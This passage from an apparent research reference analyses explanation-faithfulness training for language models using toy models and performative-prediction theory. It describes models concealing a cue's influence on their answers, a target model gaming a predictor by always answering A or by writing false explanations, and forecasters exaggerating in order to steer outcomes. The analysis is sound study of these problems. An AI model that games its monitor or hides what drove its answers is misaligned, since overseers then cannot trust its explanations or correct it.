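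The text term may cause most of the change in behavior. Once a model has written that it will go along with the user, it is almost certain to answer B, so p(y|x,e) is close to 1 and the original-answer term can barely increase it. So a large update to the text and a small update to the answer don't show that training changed only how the model explains itself. The new reasoning habits can also appear when the model works through the question without the cue, and may change the counterfactual answer.

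How far this applies depends on how much the answer depends on the reasoning. On some tasks, the answer depends on it completely. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues that when a model has to carry out a problem's steps one after another, replacing its chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on that reasoning lowers accuracy to what the model could achieve without reasoning, however it was trained. Changing the content of the reasoning on such a task is therefore bound to affect the answers.

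*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that models often settle on an answer to simpler questions before they start to reason. The experiments replace the reasoning with an ellipsis, or insert a mistake that implies the opposite answer, and check whether the model still gives its original answer. If it does, the model didn't need the reasoning to produce the answer, and the chain of thought works much like an explanation written afterward. Training could then add an admission without changing the answer.

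A model may also rely on some parts of its reasoning more than others. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests the hypothesis that the final answer depends mostly on an explicit statement such as "the answer is X" and less on the steps before it. If so, training could rewrite most of the reasoning without affecting behavior, as long as that statement stayed the same. Changing a few words of the statement, however, could reverse the answer.

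### A toy model of the two pulls

The following toy model, which is this reference's own, gives a rough estimate of how strongly the reward favors admitting a cue over ignoring it. In this toy model, each question has two options and a cue, and explanations never falsely blame the cue. Let *a* be the cue influence rate, and let *v* be the *admission rate*, the share of cue-driven answers whose explanation names the cue. If the explanation names the cue, the predictor guesses that the model would choose the other option without it. Otherwise, the predictor guesses that the answer would stay the same.

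The predictor is right on the 1 − a of questions where the cue made no difference. It is also right on the av of questions where the cue changed the answer and the explanation says so. Its accuracy, which is also the average reward, is therefore

R = (1 − a) + av.

The predictor fails only when the model follows the cue without admitting it, which happens on a(1 − v) of questions. The pull on each quantity is the derivative of R:

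∂R/∂v = a and ∂R/∂a = −(1 − v).

Plausible starting values are a = 0.35 and v = 0.12. The first is the share of questions on which cues flipped gpt-oss-120b's answer in experiments by Hase and Potts. The second is how often a predictor detected a cue's influence on the same model before training, though on a different set of questions. With these values, the predictor's accuracy is 69%. The pull toward admitting the cue is 0.35, and the pull toward not following it is 0.88, about two and a half times as strong.

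Admitting the cue's influence more often helps only on the 35% of questions where the cue changes the answer, while each answer that stops following the cue removes a case that had an 88% chance of fooling the predictor. The training signal pushes harder toward not following the cue than toward admitting its influence whenever a + v is less than 1. At an influence rate of 35%, this holds until the model admits 65% of its cue-driven answers.

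Whether the model first learns to admit the cue's influence or to ignore the cue, that change removes most of the incentive for the other. If the model comes to admit 95% of its cue-driven answers, the pull toward ignoring the cue shrinks to 0.05, because the model no longer loses much reward by following the cue openly. The pull toward admission likewise shrinks to 0.05 if the influence rate falls to 5%, because the model then rarely has anything to admit.

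Suppose that each small training step changes the influence rate *a* and the admission rate *v* in proportion to the pulls on them. Then (1 − v)² − a² stays constant throughout training, so the starting values determine where the model ends up. If the model starts at 35% influence and 12% admission, its admission rate will have risen only to 19% when its influence rate reaches zero. The predictor is then right every time. But if later training made the model follow cues again, it would conceal their influence in about four out of five of the resulting answers.

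The toy setup does not distinguish between two ways the influence rate can fall. The model can stop answering Sydney when the cue is present, so it says Canberra both times, or it can start answering Sydney without the cue, so it says Sydney both times. A fixed label removes the direct pull toward Sydney but leaves the full pull toward Canberra.

### Paying extra for admitted influence

In the toy model, 1 − a is the no-explanation baseline and av is the explanation gain. This suggests a remedy: reward the gain more than the baseline. If a correct guess counts *w* times as much when the explanation made the difference, the average reward becomes

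R = (1 − a) + wav,

and the pulls become

∂R/∂v = wa and ∂R/∂a = wv − 1.

The pull on the influence rate is negative when the admission rate v is below 1/w, so the model gains by ignoring the cue. Above 1/w, the pull is positive, and the model gains by following the cue and saying so. With w = 1, the pull never becomes positive, because v cannot exceed 1. With w = 5, the pull starts at −0.40, reaches zero at an admission rate of 20%, and is positive above that. With w = 10, the pull is positive from the start.

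The weight can therefore make the behavior worse while the explanations improve. If *a* and *v* again change in proportion to their pulls, a weight of 5 first lowers the influence rate from 35% to 34%. The rate returns to 35% when the model admits 28% of its cue-driven answers, and reaches 87% when it admits all of them. However, Hase and Potts report that in actual training, a weight of 5 kept influence roughly constant in sufficiently large models.

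Rewarding only the explanation gain would not avoid the problem. The reward would be *av*, so the model would gain by being swayed as long as it sometimes admitted it, and would score highest by following every cue and admitting it every time. In the toy model, the normalized simulatability gain is *av* divided by *a*, or *v*, so it rises only if the model admits the cue's influence more often. But it is an average over many questions and is undefined when the cue has no influence, so it would be awkward to use as a reward for individual responses.

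### What the toy model leaves out

Developers often reward correct answers too, and that changes the pull on the influence rate. On a two-option question, a cue that changes the answer either corrects a mistake or causes one. Let *h* be the share of changed answers that the cue corrects, and let *c* be the weight on correctness. With w = 1, the pull on *a* becomes

∂R/∂a = −(1 − v) + c(2h − 1).

A correctness reward with c = 1 strengthens the pull toward ignoring the cue from −0.88 to −1.68 if the cue is right in only 10% of the cases where it changes the answer. If the cue is right in 90% of those cases, the pull weakens to −0.08, because ignoring the cue then lowers accuracy. Hase and Potts did not reward correctness, but their cue pointed to the wrong option 80% of the time, so a correctness reward would probably have discouraged their model from following it.

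The toy model also omits negative examples, which are responses that training makes less probable. When an explanation misleads the predictor, Hase and Potts lower the joint probability of that reasoning and its answer. This discourages cue-driven answers whose reasoning doesn't acknowledge the cue, but the responses that become more probable instead could either acknowledge the cue or ignore it. A positive example is more specific because it shows the model a complete alternative.

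Finally, training may change what a model writes more easily than what it answers, or the reverse. Suppose the admission rate responds *k* times as strongly to a pull as the influence rate does. The constant quantity is then (1 − v)² − ka², and the same starting point leads to very different models depending on *k*.

| How much more easily admission changes (k) | Cue influence rate at the end | Admission rate at the end | Predictor's accuracy at the end |
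|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 34% | 100% | 100% |

The outcome changes at about k = 6.3. Below that value, the model stops following cues before it has learned to disclose all the ones it follows. Above it, the model learns to disclose them all while it still follows some. The predictor's final accuracy is 100% in both cases.

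The value of *k* depends partly on the training method. Plain reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces now and then. If the model admits a cue in 12% of the relevant samples but almost never ignores it, training has more examples of admission to reinforce. If the model often switches between the two answers, ignoring the cue may be the easier change. Hase and Potts instead have an untrained copy of the model rewrite misleading reasoning to say that the cue influenced the answer, and then train on the rewritten text. This gives the model examples of admission even for questions on which it would never have admitted the cue by itself, but it also teaches the model to keep giving the cue-driven answer.

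## Stability and optimality when predictions shape what they predict

Training a target model against a predictor changes the answers and explanations that the predictor will see next. The developer may then refit the predictor to the new answers, train the target model against it, and repeat. *Performative prediction* is the part of machine-learning theory that studies such loops. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes what it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that saying "I apologize" performs an apology rather than describing one.

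Some performative predictions fulfill themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give the example of a platform that predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes a click more likely. Others defeat themselves, as when a traffic service reports an empty road and drivers fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made reliable economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. On a plot of the outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast.

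### Two definitions of a good predictor

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. Let φ stand for the predictor's parameters, since θ already stands for the target model's weights. Let z be one example, made up of what the predictor sees and the outcome it has to predict, and let ℓ(z; φ) be the predictor's loss on that example. The *distribution map* D assigns to each φ the distribution of examples that arises once predictor φ is in use. The *performative risk* is the predictor's average loss on the data it brings about:

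PR(φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z drawn from D(φ).

Changing φ changes this number in two ways, because φ determines both the guesses and the data. The *decoupled performative risk* separates the two roles:

DPR(φ, φ′) = E[ℓ(z; φ′)], with z drawn from D(φ).

This is the loss of predictor φ′ on the data that predictor φ brought about. Two definitions follow from it.

- φ is *performatively stable* if DPR(φ, φ) ≤ DPR(φ, φ′) for every φ′.
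- φ is *performatively optimal* if DPR(φ, φ) ≤ DPR(φ′, φ′) for every φ′.

A predictor is stable if no other predictor would do better on the data it produces. It is optimal if no other predictor would do better when put into use and judged on the data that result. Anyone can check stability by fitting the best predictor to current data. Checking optimality is much harder, because current data generally don't show what would happen under a different predictor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

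Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X equals +1 or −1, the predictor gives the chance of heads as ½ + φX, and the true chance is ½ + μX + εφX. μ is the bias the coin would have without the forecast, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. With squared error as the loss, the stable predictor is φ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is φ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The following values are for μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and X = +1.

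| Predictor | φ | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is accurate. The optimal forecast exaggerates the chance of heads, which makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A statistician who refitted the optimal predictor to the data it produced would correct 83% to 77% and lose this advantage. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that similar cases exist for every loss in a broad class designed to reward honest forecasts, not just squared error.

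### When retraining converges

Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. In *repeated risk minimization*, the developer fits the best predictor to the current data, deploys it, collects the resulting data, and fits again. In the coin example, φ goes from 0.20 to 0.24, then to 0.248, with each round removing four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable value of 0.25.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The three constants have the following meanings.

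- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data move when the predictor changes. If φ moves by some distance, the distribution of examples moves by at most ε times that distance. The distance between distributions is the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, the *smoothness*, limits how quickly the slope of the loss (its gradient with respect to φ) changes when the data or φ change.
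- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of φ. With high curvature, the loss is a steep bowl, and a small push barely moves its lowest point.

The condition comes from tracing a change in φ through one round of retraining. If φ moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most εβ/γ, a ratio usually written ρ. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ρ. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε, or 0.2.

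Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal point, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data when the predictor is fixed. Stable and optimal points are therefore close together if predictions have little influence on the data (small ε), if the loss is not very sensitive to the data (small L), or if the loss rises sharply away from the best predictor (large γ). For the coin, the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.08.

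The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible predictor. In one version, φ lies between −1 and 1, the data consist of the single value z = 0.75φ, and the loss is −φz + φ²/2. The performative risk is then −φ²/4, so the best choices are 1 and −1. Here ρ is 0.75, low enough to guarantee convergence. A developer who starts at φ = 1 has a loss of −0.25. Retraining moves φ to 0.75, where the loss is −0.14, and then to 0.56, where it is −0.08. Eventually φ converges to 0, where the loss is 0, its maximum. Each refit lowers the loss on the current data, but the resulting shift in the data raises it by more.

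If small changes in the predictor can cause large jumps in the data, there may be no stable point. Suppose an app forecasts the chance that a road will jam, and drivers avoid the road whenever the forecast is 50% or more. A forecast of 100% leaves the road empty, so retraining changes the forecast to 0%, and then the road jams. The forecast keeps alternating between 100% and 0% and is wrong every time. The best forecast here is 50%. This example is a traffic version of one by Perdomo and colleagues.

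### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the decoupled risk to show that a predictor can succeed in two ways. Let φ₀ be the predictor now in use and φ its replacement. Then

PR(φ) = DPR(φ₀, φ) + [DPR(φ, φ) − DPR(φ₀, φ)].

The first term is the new predictor's loss on the current data. Lowering it is *learning*, as in ordinary machine learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the new predictor's effect on the data. Making it negative is *steering*. When the coin's forecaster moves from the stable predictor to the optimal one, the first term rises from 0.188 to 0.194 because the new predictor fits the current coin less well. The steering term is −0.011, so the total loss still falls.

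Steering need not be harmful. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and want to make those predictions wrong by helping the students.

### The target model as the population

Explanation training fits this framework if the predictor is the forecaster and the target model is the coin. That comparison is this report's own, but *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) makes a related one. It treats self-evolving language models as performative because updating such a model can change the data it later trains on.

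In explanation training, φ stands for the predictor's parameters, and D(φ) is the behavior of a target model trained against that predictor. Each example *z* contains the original question *x*, the explanation *e*, the answer *y*, the altered question *x′* and the target model's answer to it, *y′*. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so the performative risk is the predictor's error rate after the target model has adapted. The predictor is stable if no other predictor would guess this target model's answers more accurately. It is optimal if no other predictor would have a lower error rate when the target model is trained against that other predictor instead.

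The fit is imperfect, mainly because the target model receives its reward exactly when the predictor is correct. Loan applicants want loans and drivers want short trips, so their responses may help or hurt the forecaster. The target model's reward aligns with the predictor's, unless the developer adds other rewards or penalties.

The predictor is also often *frozen*, meaning the developer never updates it. The first term of the split then stays the same, so any change in the predictor's accuracy counts as steering. In the toy model of cue influence and admission, a frozen predictor's accuracy starts at 69% and can reach 100%. All 31 percentage points are steering, whether the target model learned to admit the cue or to ignore it. Steering therefore includes improvements in honesty, so separating it from learning does not separate changes in the explanation from changes in the behavior.

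Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a predictor can influence its inputs, called *features*, as well as the outcomes. This distinction helps only a little in telling whether the explanation or the behavior changed. In explanation training, the features are *x*, *e*, *y* and *x′*, and the outcome is *y′*. A target model that admits the cue changes only *e*. One that stops following the cue changes *e* and *y*, which are both features. The outcome changes only if the model starts answering Sydney without the user's remark. Telling an admission from a change in behavior therefore requires comparing *e* and *y* separately.

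Two further assumptions of the original theory are doubtful here. The first is that the distribution map has no memory, so a given predictor always produces the same data. A target model keeps its weights between rounds, so its response depends on which predictors it trained against before and for how long. The second, which the convergence theorem needs, is that the loss is shaped like a single bowl and the data respond smoothly to changes in the predictor. A large language model's loss is not bowl-shaped in its weights, and a slight change in the predictor can flip its guess from A to B, which reverses the direction in which training pushes the target model. The theory's definitions still apply, but the theorem does not guarantee convergence in this setting.

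### The predictor that always guesses A

If a predictor guesses A whatever it reads, the target model is rewarded whenever it answers A to the altered question. If training can change that answer and nothing else constrains it, the target model learns to answer A every time, and the predictor's loss falls to zero. Loss cannot go below zero, so no other predictor does better on these data, which makes "always A" stable. It is also optimal, since no other predictor could do better on any data.

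The explanations do not contribute to this success. The reward is the same whichever explanation the target model writes, so the text term in the gradient averages out to zero. A predictor can therefore be both stable and optimal even if the target model is not at all honest.

Many other rules have the same property. The table lists four such rules for two-option questions, each paired with a behavior that makes the predictor right every time.

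| Predictor's rule | What the target model does | What its explanations contain |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess A | Answers A whenever the cue is absent | Anything |
| Guess that removing the cue changes nothing | Gives the same answer with and without the cue | Anything |
| Guess a change if the text blames the cue, and no change if it denies the cue's influence | May follow some cues | A correct statement of whether the cue changed the answer |
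| Guess a change if the text denies the cue's influence, and no change if it blames the cue | May follow some cues | A false statement of whether the cue changed the answer |

All four predictors are stable and optimal. Like rules about which side of the road to drive on, each works if everyone follows it. Only the third requires the target model to report the cue's influence correctly, and neither stability nor optimality distinguishes it from the others. The convergence theorem guarantees exactly one stable point, so its conditions must fail when several of these predictors are available. A fully compliant target model produces too many stable points, a different problem from the traffic example, which had none.

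A fixed label for *y′* removes the first case but not the second, because the target model can still learn to give its recorded answer when the cue is present. A predictor that expects no change will then be right whatever the text contains.

Stability is more informative if the target model complies only partly. Suppose it still answers B to 10% of the altered questions. If its explanations indicate which ones, a predictor that reads them will beat "always A", so "always A" is no longer stable. If the explanations give no indication, "always A" may remain stable with a loss of 10%. A failure of stability can therefore show that a predictor ignores useful text, although useful text may still be false, as in the table's last row.

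### How a penalty on drift changes the result

A small calculation, also this reference's own, shows how the outcome depends on the target model's freedom to change. The predictor sees no explanation and states a probability *p* that the target model will answer A. Before training, the target model does so on 60% of questions. Training lowers the predictor's squared error, but a penalty of κ(q − 0.6)² discourages the target model from moving its share of A answers, *q*, away from 60%. The best response for the target model is

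q = 0.6 + (p − 0.5)/κ,

limited to values between 0 and 1. The ratio ρ is 1/κ, so the theorem guarantees convergence when κ is greater than 1. The next table shows where retraining ends if the first forecast is 60%, and which forecast is optimal. Without any response from the target model, the error would be 0.24.

| Penalty κ | Stable forecast reached | Share of A answers | Error | Optimal forecast | Share of A answers | Error |
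|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 100% | 85% | 0.150 |
| 4 | 63% | 63% | 0.232 | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

With the weak penalty, the first forecast determines the result. If retraining began with a forecast below 40%, the target model would end up never answering A, and the predictor would again have no loss. With the strong penalty, there is one stable point, close to the original behavior, and the optimal predictor gains almost nothing by exaggerating. In the middle row, the stable and optimal predictors are very different. The stable one predicts the target model's behavior accurately, while the optimal one forecasts A with certainty because that forecast raises the target model's probability of answering A from 70% to 85%.

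### Retraining and anticipation

When retraining and ordinary gradient descent converge, they reach stable points because they treat the current data as fixed. Izzo and colleagues split the gradient into a part that holds the data fixed and a part that comes from the shift in the data. At the coin's stable value of 0.25, the first part is zero and the second is −0.1. A larger φ would still lower the risk, but a developer who looks only at the first part sees no reason to change φ.

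Reaching an optimal point requires anticipating the predictor's own influence. A developer can deploy slightly different predictors and compare the results to find the local slope of the performative risk. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that first estimates how the data respond to the predictor and then chooses the predictor that would do best under this estimate. Methods that follow the slope can get stuck, since the performative risk may have several low points even when the ordinary loss has one. Miller and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, and the data also satisfy a condition on how the effects of two predictors combine. When these conditions fail, a developer may have to search widely. Each trial yields a whole distribution of data, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe search methods that also use it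 to test predictors not yet deployed.

A team that alternates between training the target model and refitting the predictor is retraining, and is looking for a stable point. A team that trains a target model against each of several predictors and keeps the most accurate pair is looking for an optimal point, even if it doesn't intend to. With the middle penalty in the calculation above, the first team would end with a forecast of 70%, and the second would choose the predictor that always predicts A.

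Krueger and colleagues call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve performance, and *hidden* if it is present but the learner does not learn to pursue it. In their test with random numbers, this kind of selection among many learners led learners to pursue an incentive that gradient descent had left hidden.

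Their second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. A learner that always defects therefore scores −½ per round, and one that always cooperates scores 0. The learners' objective was to maximize only the current reward, so the intended behavior was to defect. A simple reinforcement learner did, while large populations with selection often learned to cooperate.

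Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs even without selection. The learner usually repeated its last move, so cooperative moves tended to follow other cooperative moves, and it credited the current move with a reward that came from the previous one. Something similar could happen in explanation training if the predictor is refitted quickly. A target model that gives A more often makes the next predictor more accurate, and an update based only on the current reward might still reinforce that habit. Krueger and colleagues did not show that this happens with language models.

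They also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Selection raised the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers sooner. It increased these changes only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and reduced them in weaker ones. So if a weak predictor doesn't steer what it predicts, that is poor evidence that a stronger one won't.

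To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of a learner's influence went to whichever learner came next. This *context swapping* greatly reduced the problem in both tests but did not work well in the news simulation. The equivalent in explanation training would be to score each predictor on target models trained against other predictors, which amounts to measuring the decoupled risk.

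### Stability without assumptions about the response

Results from 2025 and 2026 make stability much easier to achieve, so it is weaker evidence of anything else. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) considers *multicalibrated* forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the time. A multicalibrated forecaster also meets this standard within each of many groups of cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is equivalent to *outcome indistinguishability*, meaning that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from ones generated at random according to the forecasts.

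Perdomo proves that a learner can find such forecasts efficiently if they influence outcomes but not features, even when the outcomes jump as the forecast changes. If the set of tests is suitable, these forecasts are also stable under squared error. But they can have the highest possible performative risk. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. A predictor that alternates at random between 50% and slightly more passes essentially every test, but its squared error is about 0.25 because the event's probability stays near 50%. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an error of only 0.01. Someone who saw only the alternating predictor's data would conclude that the event was inherently unpredictable.

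Finding a single stable predictor is harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem becomes intractable in general once ρ is slightly above 1, even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly. It is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, in a general game.

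Choosing among several predictors at random avoids this obstacle. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, start from *online learning*, where a learner updates its predictor after every round. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. With a *no-regret* algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero, even if an adversary picks the data after seeing the predictor. The guarantee therefore also holds when a population responds to the predictor. They conclude, without assuming anything about how the data respond, that a random choice among all the predictors used so far is stable, up to an error equal to the average regret.

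In the road example, retraining on only the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. If the app instead forecasts the average of all past outcomes, its forecasts might run 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, and so on, settling near 50%. The resulting mixture of forecasts is nearly stable and, in this case, nearly optimal.

Each new predictor requires a deployment, which for explanation training means another round of training the target model. With gradient descent on a convex loss, cutting the permitted error δ to a tenth can take 100 times as many rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs only about d·log(1/δ) deployments, where *d* is the number of parameters, and proves that, when δ is small, no method can guarantee to reduce this by more than a factor of about log *d*. The method produces a mixture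 of predictors, and if ρ is at most 1 and the loss is well behaved, averaging their parameters gives a single stable predictor. The method is impractical for a predictor with billions of parameters, but it might suit a small classifier that reads explanations. Both papers also rely on convex losses or on algorithms with known regret bounds, which large language models generally lack.

Farina and Perdomo extend the first result to data that depend on every predictor used so far, which is closer to the case of a target model that keeps its weights between rounds. If a monitoring team updates its predictor with a no-regret algorithm, the sequence of predictors is guaranteed to do about as well, on average, as any fixed predictor would have done on the same transcripts. This holds whether the target model became more honest, started answering A to everything, or did not change at all. Farina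 and Perdomo leave open which conditions on the distribution map would make stable points optimal as well. Answering that question would not settle whether the explanations are honest, since "always A" can already be both stable and optimal.

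## Whether training for predictability makes behavior bland

Rewarding a model whenever someone correctly guesses its behavior may make that behavior *bland*, meaning that it varies less and is closer to what a predictor would guess without help. For example, a predictor that always guesses A does best when the model always answers A. The argument that this training makes behavior bland has four premises.

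1. An accurate forecast tends to score higher when the outcome is more certain.
2. Anyone who can influence the outcome therefore gains by making it more certain.
3. Training for predictability changes the target model's behavior.
4. Nothing else holds that behavior in place.

The theory behind premises 1 and 2 comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues. The application to explanation training is original to this reference. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and whether they hold depends on the training method.

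### Why certainty scores well

A *scoring rule* rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is *proper* if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report would lower their expected score. The logarithmic score, for example, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The usual loss for training language models to predict text is this score with the sign reversed.

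Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected log score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.611. Reporting 90% would give −0.765, and reporting 50%, −0.693. Honest reporting gives the best expected score here because the forecast has no effect on the rain.

Honest forecasters do not all score equally well, however. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected log score is

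G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is the entropy with its sign reversed, measured in nats. It is −0.693 at 50%, −0.325 at 90% and 0 at 100%. An honest forecaster in a desert will outscore an equally honest one in a changeable climate.

The graph of G is *convex*, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl. According to a theorem published by Gneiting and Raftery in 2007, this is true of every proper scoring rule. For any fixed report, the expected score is a weighted average of two fixed scores, so it forms a straight line when plotted against the true chance. Under a proper rule, an honest report gives the highest expected score at each point, so G follows the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upward.

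Under the log score, an honest forecast has its lowest expected score at 50%, because the rule treats both outcomes alike. Accuracy, the basic reward in explanation training, is also lowest at an even split if the predictor knows how often the target model gives each answer. Convexity alone does not guarantee this, because a proper rule can favor one outcome so strongly that the expected score keeps rising as that outcome's probability goes from 0% to 100%.

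### A forecast that can cause a bank run

In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts a run with probability *p*, the actual chance becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate because they make the product zero, so f(p) equals p. Such forecasts are called *fixed points*. The table gives their expected log scores and those of two inaccurate forecasts calculated from the same formula.

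| Forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | −0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.252 |

If the AI could report only fixed points, 10% and 90% would score equally well and 60% would score worse, although the bank's customers would certainly prefer 10%. If it could report anything, its highest-scoring forecast would be about 97%, which would make a run almost certain, because the score rewards certainty even when the outcome is a disaster.

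The fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%, are the only performatively stable forecasts. Stability doesn't rank them, because a forecast gets no credit for changing the chance of a run. The starting forecast determines where retraining ends. If it is 50%, the next forecast is 47.6%, and later ones fall toward 10%. If it is 70%, the next is 71.8%, and later ones rise toward 90%.

Retraining also moves away from 60%, but for a different reason. The curve is steep there, so each round enlarges a small error by about a fifth. With a flatter curve, retraining could settle on an uncertain forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that AI forecasters trained this way would probably be safer than ones that maximize their score, because they would not choose among outcomes to reduce uncertainty.

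### How far the best forecast strays from the truth

The exaggeration in the bank example is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if the response to forecasts is a randomly chosen smooth function, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it assigns some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

With two outcomes, a designer who knows the most that the forecast can influence the outcome can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. Such rules are impractical because the stakes vary enormously: a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. Even with such a rule, the forecaster would prefer either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee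 grows at least in proportion to the influence.

The errors were often large in simulations with a quadratic scoring rule. With two outcomes, if each percentage point in the forecast moves the actual chance by half a point, the forecast that scores best can be wrong by up to about 25 points. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average error was about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7. Errors tended to be larger when the accurate forecast was already far from an even split, so the incentive to exaggerate was strongest when the outcome was already fairly predictable.

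*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that whether forecasters do best by overstating or understating their confidence depends on how the forecast affects the outcome. If an event has an original chance of 70% and moves a quarter of the way toward the forecast, the best forecast under a quadratic rule is 80%. Penalizing the forecaster by the square of the misstatement reduces this to 73%. In a second model, extreme forecasts push the chance back toward 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory seems assured. Forecasters then do best by understating their confidence, which keeps the outcome from becoming less predictable. Chan proposes a constant payment with a penalty for failing an audit, but he says it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way.

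In explanation training, the target model can change the outcome without influencing anyone, because the outcome is its own answer. Premise 2 therefore applies more directly to the model than to a newspaper.

### Certain is not the same as bland

The argument so far gives a reason why behavior might become more certain, but not why it should become ordinary. A model that always picks the smallest city when several answers are defensible is eccentric, but anyone who knows this habit can predict its choices perfectly. Whether the habit survives training depends on what the predictor knows.

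Suppose each question has one ordinary answer and one eccentric answer, and the explanations give no useful information. A frozen predictor that relies on its own judgment predicts the ordinary answer 90% of the time. A second predictor, which has learned from the target model's past answers, predicts the answer the target gives most often.

| Target model | Reward from the frozen predictor | Reward from the predictor that knows the record |
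|---|---|---|
| Always gives the ordinary answer | 90% | 100% |
| Gives each answer half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Always gives the eccentric answer | 10% | 100% |

The frozen predictor gives less reward to a model that consistently gives an unusual answer than to one that answers at random. Its guesses pull behavior toward the ordinary answer, even if that makes the model less certain for a while. The predictor that knows the target model's record rewards consistently ordinary and consistently unusual answers equally, so it pulls the model toward whichever answer the model already gives more often. Frozen language models that have not seen this record and rely partly on their own guesses are closer to the first predictor.

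Good explanations weaken this pull. Its strength is the predictor's accuracy on ordinary answers minus its accuracy on eccentric ones, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the table. If the target model explained its habit well enough for the predictor to predict 85% of the eccentric answers, the pull would fall to 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. A reward for predictability can therefore leave unusual behavior almost unchanged if the explanations make it predictable.

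The predictor's guesses may also be biased in a way that has little to do with blandness. The predictors tested by Mayne and colleagues too often expected the answer to change when the question was altered. A target model rewarded for matching such predictions could learn to change its answers more often.

### When agreement is the only reward

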